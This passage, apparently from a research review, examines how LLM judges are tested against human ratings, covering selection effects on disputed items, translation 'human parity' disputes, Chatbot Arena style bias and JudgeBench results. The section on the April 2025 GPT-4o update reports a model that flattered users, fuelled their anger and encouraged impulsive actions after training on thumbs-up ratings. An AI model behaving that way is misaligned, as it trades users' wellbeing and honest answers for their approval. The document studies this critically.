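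Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that a judge shares with people. It also becomes uninformative when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement among people (alpha) fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold, with an alpha of 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Agreement this low is awkward for anyone who defends preference as the target, because it leaves very little shared preference for a judge to match.

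A judge that matches the average rater may still disagree with some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool. The researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters.

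### How an ordinary rater can seem to beat the panel

A judge that passes these tests can replace a rater. Some results seem to show more, because the judges agree with the panel better than its own members do, especially on disputed items. A simple example shows how even an ordinary person acting as the "judge" can get this result.

Suppose three people mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. For each answer, each rater independently has an 80% chance of giving the verdict most people would give. A fourth person, who rates in the same way, acts as the judge.

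| Verdicts of the three raters | Share of answers | Two of the three raters agree | Fourth person agrees with one rater | Fourth person agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
| Split two to one | 48% | 33% | 56% | 68% |
| All answers | 100% | 68% | 68% | 74% |

The fourth person is no better or worse than the other three raters, and any two of the four agree on 68% of all answers. But on answers where the three raters split, the fourth person agrees with their majority 68% of the time, while the three agree with each other only 33% of the time.

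Selection accounts for 23 points of this 35-point lead. The answers are in this group because the three raters disagreed about them, so the raters rarely match one another here. The fourth person's verdicts played no part in the selection. Pooling accounts for the other 12 points, since a majority is easier to match than an individual. On the unanimous answers, selection has the opposite effect and makes the fourth person look much worse than the three raters.

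Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude 3 Sonnet, which fell short of human agreement on clear items and exceeded it on disputed ones. We therefore can't tell from this pattern alone whether a judge is better or worse than a person. They also show that random labels can seem to do well on disputed items, because when two people disagree, a third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other.

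### Comparing judges with a held-out person

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for these effects in three published software-engineering datasets. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code for content, conciseness and fluency. In another, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, for how well they explained what had changed and why. In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The researchers used the judge that each original study had reported as best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

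All six raters gave the same score for "what" on only 8.5% of the commit messages, and on 45% their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

The usual test compares the judge with the median human rating. To compare people with the judge fairly, He and colleagues held out each person in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. The table shows alpha for all items. "Raters with each other" is the baseline earlier studies used.

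| Quality rated | Raters with each other | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
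| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The original judges scored higher than people on "why" and readability under the older baseline, but they scored lower than a held-out person in all nine rows. The gap was only 0.03 on "why" and could be due to chance on readability, but the other seven gaps were statistically significant.

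Newer models did not consistently improve on the original judge. Claude Opus 4.8 beat it in four rows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat it in two. None of them matched a held-out person in any row. Two systems that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini did no better overall, although both scored above the held-out person on readability.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the newer models are poor judges. He et al. reused the original studies' prompts word for word instead of adapting them to the newer models. Alpha also falls when a judge ranks summaries exactly as people do but scores each one a point lower. GPT-5.5's alpha of −0.01 for conciseness could mean that it cannot distinguish wordy summaries from concise ones, or that it applies a stricter standard than the raters. Where the quality is a matter of taste, a judge that is too strict for its intended readers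 still predicts their opinions badly.

#### Where the judges seemed to win

On some disputed items, the original judges appeared to outperform people, even when the researchers compared them with a held-out person. When all three raters gave a summary different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out person's agreement was close to zero.

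To see how much of this lead came from selection, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a person as the judge. They held out one rater, used the other two to pick the disputed summaries, and measured the held-out rater's lead over those two. The held-out rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. An ordinary rater therefore looks even more "superhuman" than the model under this method.

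For the commit messages, pooling explained most of GPT-4's apparent advantage. On the 200 messages whose "why" scores varied most, GPT-4 agreed with the median at 0.63, while raters agreed with each other at 0.40. The held-out person reached 0.57, so GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Using three of the six raters to select the disputed messages and the other three to evaluate the judge reduced the lead to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual raters instead of the median, but that comparison does not correct for selection.

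Choosing clear items by the raters' agreement also exaggerated the judges' shortfall on them, because the raters then agreed perfectly by definition. When the researchers used only the other five raters' ratings to decide which commit messages were clear, the held-out rater's agreement on those messages fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 was still significantly worse. On readability, the same correction halved Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest items from 0.27 to 0.13, a gap that could be due to chance.

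### Scoring a judge without a single correct label

He and colleagues also propose a score that uses individual ratings instead of a pooled label. They call it human-ceiling agreement (HCA):

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

For item $i$, $H_i$ is the average distance between two people's ratings, $J_i$ is the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and $R_i$ is the corresponding average for a scorer that picks ratings at random, in the proportions people use overall. A judge scores 0 if it does no better than random and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other.

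The weight $w_i$ is larger when people agree. In the researchers' example, three people rate each item, and the random scorer uses each score from 1 to 5 equally often. An item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0, because its ratings are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

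HCA again showed no consistent advantage for newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-4 on "what" (0.79 compared with 0.75) but lower on "why" (0.76 compared with 0.87). A few readability scores were above 1, which the researchers interpret as closeness to the raters' consensus, not better judgement. The weighting is useful for measuring how well a judge follows a shared opinion, but less suitable for studying differences in taste, since it ignores the items on which tastes differ most.

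If three raters give an item 1, 3 and 5 and an LLM judge gives it a 1, the usual test records an error of two points against the median, although one rater gave the same score. A defender of agreement testing can't treat that median as the truth, and a critic can't conclude that the judge noticed something the other two raters missed. If the item is a commit message, someone could compare it with the code to see whether it describes the change correctly. But all three ratings may be right if the question is how pleasant the message is to read.

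He and colleagues recommend that people continue to review disputed items and that researchers publish every individual rating along with the pooled labels. It also helps to record who gave each rating. The code-summary dataset lists three ratings for every summary but does not identify the raters, so nobody can tell whether a few unusually strict people caused much of the disagreement.

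## What happened where human ratings steered a field: machine translation and chatbot rankings

Machine translation researchers tested automatic evaluators against human judgments long before LLM judges existed. Since 2006, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected human ratings of competing translation systems. Developers rank automatic metrics by how well they correlate with such ratings, and many newer metrics are language models trained on ratings from earlier years. A fault in the ratings can therefore affect which metrics researchers trust and, in turn, which translation systems they build. Chatbot developers have relied on public votes in a similar way since 2023. In both fields, researchers later checked the ratings by other methods.

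### The dispute over human parity

In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system for translating Chinese news into English had reached "human parity". *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best machine system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5.

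The researchers were more careful than most. They mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and repeated the evaluation on several samples of text. They also said that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

But under their definition, poor raters make parity easier to reach, because noisy ratings make a significant difference harder to find. If everyone moved the slider at random, almost any system would be at parity with people. The result also depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. WMT's official reference, another human translation of the same news, scored 62.1, lower than all three of Microsoft's systems.

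#### Sentences and whole documents

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared the same machine and professional translations, but hired professional translators as raters. Four of them judged which translation better expresses the meaning of the Chinese (adequacy), and four, who didn't see the Chinese, judged which is better English (fluency). Each rater judged some single sentences and some whole articles.

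| Quality | Text shown | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professionals found no significant difference in adequacy between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. Some of the machine's errors were visible only in context. In one six-sentence article, it translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", and a rater who saw only one of these sentences had little reason to object.

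The raters did not agree closely, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. But the same people judged both sentences and articles, so differences between raters are unlikely to explain the change.

#### The source text and the raters

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Five raters ranked translations of 503 sentences in their original order. They ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's when the text was originally Chinese. For text that was originally English, they ranked Microsoft's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

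The researchers then reanalyzed the crowdworkers' scores from Microsoft's own evaluation. When they kept only the sentences that were originally Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than the machine translation. This is unusually good evidence that the choice of source text was enough to change the conclusion, because the raters, the slider and the scores all stayed the same.

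The evidence about rater skill is weaker. Two professional translators ranked the human translation significantly above the machine's, while three bilingual language-technology researchers did not. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa 0.25 vs. 0.13). With only five raters, some of these differences could reflect the individuals rather than their training.

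#### Counting the errors

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), a joint follow-up by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, added an error count. A bilingual researcher checked 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them. The machine translation contained at least one error in 118 of them, compared with 81 for the professional translation.

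A second professional translation, which an editor had polished for fluency, had errors in 103 sentences and often left out part of the meaning. Professional raters found no significant difference in adequacy between this translation and the machine's, even on whole articles, but a careless human translation is easier to beat than a good one.

The field had reason to trust crowdworkers, because earlier studies had found that their pooled ratings resembled those of "experts". But Läubli and colleagues point out that those experts were developers of translation systems, and that the translations came from older systems whose mistakes were easier to see. They recommend professional raters, whole documents, original source texts and separate ratings for fluency.

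WMT adopted two of these changes in 2019, using only original source texts and letting raters see the surrounding document. An English-to-Czech system that had outscored the human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it. Both changes came at once, along with new texts, so the reversal does not show how much each change mattered.

Another claim of parity came from WMT 2019, for German to English translation. Raters compared each translation with a human reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, a 2020 reanalysis by Toral, suggests that a second human translation may have lost points for differing from the reference, even though both could have been correct.

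### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Another response was to ask raters to mark specific errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error in the text and labels it by category, such as omission or grammar, and as major or minor. A common scoring rule gives 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A translation with one major mistranslation, two minor errors of awkward phrasing and a misplaced comma would score 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1.

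*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) applied MQM to leading systems from WMT 2020, for English to German and Chinese to English. Professional translators with access to the full documents annotated more than 100,000 translated segments, usually sentences. The professionals' scores correlated poorly with the crowdworkers' ratings and put the systems in a substantially different order. The professionals' scores also clearly separated human translations from machine ones.

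Some automatic metrics matched the MQM scores better than the crowdworkers did. If researchers had tested those metrics against the crowdworkers' ratings, they would have counted many of the metrics' better judgements as mistakes, much as crowdworkers' votes made GPT-4 look like a poor judge in Wu and Aji's experiment.

MQM scores are still human opinions. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Freitag and colleagues measured pairwise agreement between annotators at 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Agreement was higher than with simpler rating methods, but far from perfect. MQM's advantage is that a second translator can check whether the marked words are wrong, which is impossible with a bare score of 68.

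### Metrics that match people's scores but miss their errors

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human evaluators alongside automatic metrics, judging both against expert references. They found that the best metrics often placed level with the humans or above them, but warned against calling this parity.

That caution is justified because a metric trained on past ratings can learn how annotators usually turn errors into scores. A person may find the same errors as the reference annotator but weigh them differently, and so appear less accurate than the metric. Scores similar to the annotator's don't show that a metric has found the errors, because it may be relying on more general signs of quality.

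WMT's 2025 evaluation tested error-finding directly by asking automatic raters to mark the faulty characters in each translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that the best automatic raters reached an F1 score of only 9–13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. F1 is high only if a rater marks most of the characters in the reference annotation and few others. The low human score suggests that people often disagree about exactly where an error is.

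In the same evaluation, language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but simpler metrics that compare each translation with a human reference did better on individual segments (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). A system's score is an average over many segments, so a judge's random mistakes largely cancel out. A judge can therefore rank systems well and still be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular translation is safe to publish.

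#### Where models and people disagreed

WMT's organisers have continued to change their methods. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes an evaluation in which professional annotators judged translations of deliberately difficult texts, mostly using Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler relative of MQM. In ESA, annotators mark major and minor errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

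Almaghout and colleagues compared four language models with these annotators on 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators significantly more than they agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly less in 20. Nearly all the Krippendorff's alpha values, for people as well as models, were below 0.667, a conventional minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The models were not the strongest available, and two of the four ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

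Comparing a judge with people can reveal when it fails to follow its instructions. In one case, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators gave these a zero, as their instructions required, and agreed with each other at more than 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the meaning was correct, and their agreement with people was negative.

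Elsewhere, the problem seemed to be the human labels. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between two rounds of human annotation was about zero or below, while Gemini agreed with one round much more than with the other. The researchers suspect one of the rounds was unreliable and suggest using models to flag such cases for review.

#### More time and more errors

In 2024, some of WMT's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists re-evaluated eight sets of English-to-Russian translations from that year, one by a human and seven by machines. They spent a median of more than six minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the original annotations.

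The linguists' new, more detailed method accounts for only part of the increase. A separate group of evaluators, who used essentially the same ESA method as WMT's annotators, took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors per segment.

The extra work changed the ranking. WMT's ESA scores divided the eight sets into only two statistically distinct groups, while the linguists' equivalent scores divided them into seven. The linguists scored two machine systems above the human translation for accuracy but none above it for fluency, a difference that a single score would not show.

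The choice of annotators also changed how good an automatic evaluator looked. GEMBA-MQM, a tool based on GPT-4o, caught 85% of the errors marked by WMT's annotators but only 44% of those marked by the linguists. Some of the linguists' extra marks may not be real errors, since the only evidence for them is the linguists' opinion. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight, though it did not rank first overall.

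#### Telling evaluators what to look for

The *Last Translation Benchmark* of Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) replaces general ratings with specific checks. Contributors submitted 3,456 examples that most leading models translated badly, and wrote rules describing what a good translation must get right. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Several models translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. The rule for this example requires the evaluator to check the gender.

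The researchers scored translations with and without such rules, using LLM judges and, on a sample of 317 examples, people fluent in both languages. The table gives results for three translation systems and for the contributors' own translations, with Google's Gemma 4 as the judge.

| Translation by | Judge's general score | Passed every rule, according to Gemma 4 | People's score without rules | People's score with rules |
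|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 78.3 | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 43.7% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77.2 | 6.7% | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 61.8 | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

With general instructions, all six LLM judges in the study scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. A judge that misreads a sentence the same way the translator did won't detect the error. With the rules, the judges' rankings were much closer to people's, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.35 to 0.91.

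The rules changed people's ratings too. The human translations led Gemini's by 4.4 points without the rules and by 22.7 points with them. Annotators may have missed the errors at first, or the rules may have led them to treat minor faults as serious.

The benchmark can't show how well these systems translate ordinary text, because contributors had to find examples that most models failed. The human translations also have an advantage, because the same person wrote both the translation and the rules. But the results show that a judge can give high scores to translations with a known, specific fault.

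### Chatbot Arena as a target

Chatbot Arena began as a way to collect preferences, and Zheng and colleagues used its votes to test GPT-4 as a judge. It later became a prominent public ranking of language models, and researchers designed other benchmarks to predict its results. In Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with an older GPT-4's answers. Its creators justified using so few questions by showing that the results correlated strongly with Arena votes.

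#### Adjusting the ranking for style

In August 2024, Arena's operators introduced "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. In simplified form, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(s_A - s_B) + \gamma^\top (x_A - x_B)\right]}}$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, $x$ describes the style of its answer (its length and its use of headings, bold text and lists), and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give each feature. In the adjusted ranking, which uses only $s$, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

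Length and formatting were therefore linked to votes strongly enough to change the rankings. Voters weren't necessarily mistaken, since a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. The adjustment can remove credit for that information too. It also doesn't correct for features the operators did not measure, such as flattery.

#### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place Arena result for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The result came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their policies. The public version later ranked far lower.

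The gap suggests that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for the kind of conversation voters like. How much of the gain came from style is unclear, because Meta did not disclose every difference between the two versions. Some of the tuning may have made the model more useful in conversation.

#### Rankings and fixed answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared eight leading models' scores on Arena and Arena-Hard-Auto with their scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have fixed answers.

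| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The LLM judge's results correlated fairly well with human votes, but they correlated less well with the fixed-answer tests than the votes did. The judge may have reproduced the influence of style on the votes better than the influence of correctness. Eight models are too few to be sure, because a correlation of 0.65 among eight models is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

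The researchers' experiments are more informative about what the judge rewarded. They altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, making the answers much shorter lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes differed in size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error affected only one claim. Even so, a judge meant to reward correct answers should probably have penalised a major factual error more heavily.

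Feuer and colleagues also tested the effects of training models on preferences. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each already trained on a different set of example conversations, and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Earlier training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
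| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

After preference training, every model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose and its knowledge score fell. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have seen a large improvement. The before-and-after comparison links these changes to the training, but the researchers tested only small models, one preference dataset and one main training method. They also did not train on Arena's data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of public votes.

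### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users' ratings had affected the updated model, which flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

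In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward, it said, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

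Ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the model was slightly "off". Their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, people responded well to the new model, and OpenAI released it.

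The A/B tests may have measured short-term approval correctly, but it was a mistake to treat approval as sufficient evidence that the model was good for its users. Adding more users would have made the measurement more precise without revealing that problem.

The quick withdrawal does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem, because it also reversed changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The company's explanation is plausible, because it knew how it had trained the model and because Sharma and colleagues had already found that people sometimes prefer a persuasive false answer. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would need to compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included them.

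## Testing judges against known answers, proofs and outcomes

ChatGPT's users could tell OpenAI whether they liked an answer, but often not whether it was right. On some tasks, developers can check whether an answer is right without asking anyone's opinion. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, a program passes or fails its tests, and an airline's database records whether an agent cancelled a booking. Researchers can use such tasks to measure a judge's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from agreement with people, although answer keys can contain mistakes and tests can miss bugs.

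### How JudgeBench works

JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in 2024, turns questions with checkable answers into a test for judges. The researchers took questions on college-level knowledge from MMLU-Pro, on reasoning and mathematics from LiveBench, and on programming from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker graded the answers. The researchers dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

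Because one model wrote both answers, they tend to be similar in style, and a judge can't succeed by recognising the better model. The method also selects for subtle errors. Tan and colleagues reasoned that if a model answers a question inconsistently, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Any other combination counts as wrong.

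Under this rule, the score expected from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A judge that consistently followed something irrelevant, such as which answer was longer, would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe the first score as no better than guessing, but that is true only if the guesses stay the same when the answers are swapped. Very low scores, such as the 13% of a specially trained judge called PandaLM, probably reflect sensitivity to order more than a preference for wrong answers. Order doesn't affect reward models, because they rate each answer separately. The five that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 64%.

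#### Where judges stand now

Models that reason at length before answering did much better from the start. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and its o3-mini scored 80.9% at the highest reasoning effort setting.

Three studies report even higher scores. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on the original pairs and 270 more that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) showed each pair in only one order. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) showed both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that was right in only one order got half credit.

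| Judge | Score | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Must be right in both orders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Must be right in both orders |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | Must be right in both orders |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | Grades out of 10, both sets of pairs |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | One order |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | Average of both orders |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Average of both orders |

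The newer scoring rules are more lenient, but they don't explain the improvement. Even if every mistake Opus 5.5 made had occurred in only one of the two orders, the original rule would have given it 89.4%. Some of the newer models may have seen JudgeBench's questions in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2024. Tan and colleagues suspected the same of RewardBench, an older benchmark where the best model had scored 97% on the reasoning questions.

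Reasoning accounts for much of the gain. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning, about nine points lower than with it. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% when Subramanian turned reasoning on, although he tested the reasoning version in only one order.

Reasoning helped less on LLMBar, a 2023 forerunner of JudgeBench. Each pair contains one answer that follows the user's instructions and one that doesn't, so here too the correct verdict doesn't depend on taste. GPT-5.6 scored 87.8% without reasoning and 89.6% with it. Reasoning seems to help a judge more with working out a hard problem than with noticing that an answer has ignored a request.

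#### The model that writes the test

JudgeBench is unfair to the model that wrote its answers, because it includes only questions that model answered unreliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs of its own. The other judges ranked in roughly the same order on both sets.

The bias can also favor the model that writes the test. In *RankJudge* (2026), a language model writes the pairs of conversations that judges compare. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place as a judge and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges barely moved. Writing the test hurt in JudgeBench, perhaps because JudgeBench, unlike RankJudge, builds its pairs from the writer's failures on hard questions. Either way, a benchmark's results are least trustworthy for the model that wrote it.

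### Should correctness always come before style?

JudgeBench assumes that a correct answer should rank above an incorrect one, which is easy to defend when the question has a definite answer and both responses attempt it. It does not test whether Tan and colleagues were right to put instruction following first, correctness second and style last.

The ordering is harder to defend as a strict rule for all judging. Suppose a parent asks for a child's medicine dose, explained in at most 50 words. One answer gives the right dose in 53 words, and another gives the wrong dose in 48. A judge that put instruction following first would choose the dangerous answer. Correctness also comes in degrees, and a clear explanation with a trivial error in a date may be more useful than a fully correct one that the reader can't follow.

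Tan and colleagues did not apply the ordering strictly themselves. Under a strict ordering, a correct answer that ignored the requested format could lose to a wrong answer that followed it. Their automatic checker sometimes marked correct solutions wrong because they were badly formatted, so the researchers also had GPT-4o mini grade the solutions regardless of format. They removed responses for which its grade differed from the checker's. This was sensible, because pairs that differed only in formatting would have tested the wrong ability.

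The part of the ordering that puts correctness above style has better support, and judges often violate it. RM-Bench shows this better than JudgeBench because it presents right and wrong content in plainer and more elaborate versions, while JudgeBench's answers are similar in style. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

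### Judges that cannot answer the question

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve JudgeBench's questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The other three models also had fairly similar scores on the two tasks. GPT-4o was more accurate at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% compared with 58.9%), but less accurate in programming (59.5% compared with 73.8%), so checking a program evidently isn't always easier than writing one.

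These averages don't show whether a judge makes its mistakes on the questions it can't solve itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for their 2023 study. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The finance professionals marked the answers to their own questions. Any error made an answer incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

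Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa, when they had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The results are split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
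| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o's verdicts were much less reliable on questions it could not answer itself, so it would look like a good judge on a test made up mostly of questions it could answer. Giving it its own answer as a reference made its verdicts on the questions it could not answer even less reliable, presumably because it then compared both responses with a wrong answer.

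A correct reference removed most of the difference, and it did not have to come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed were right. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

Part of the benefit may arise because the human markers also saw the human-written solution. A judge given the same solution would tend to repeat any mistake it led them to make. The solutions were carefully checked, so this is unlikely to explain an increase as large as Phi-4's, from −0.08 to 0.75.

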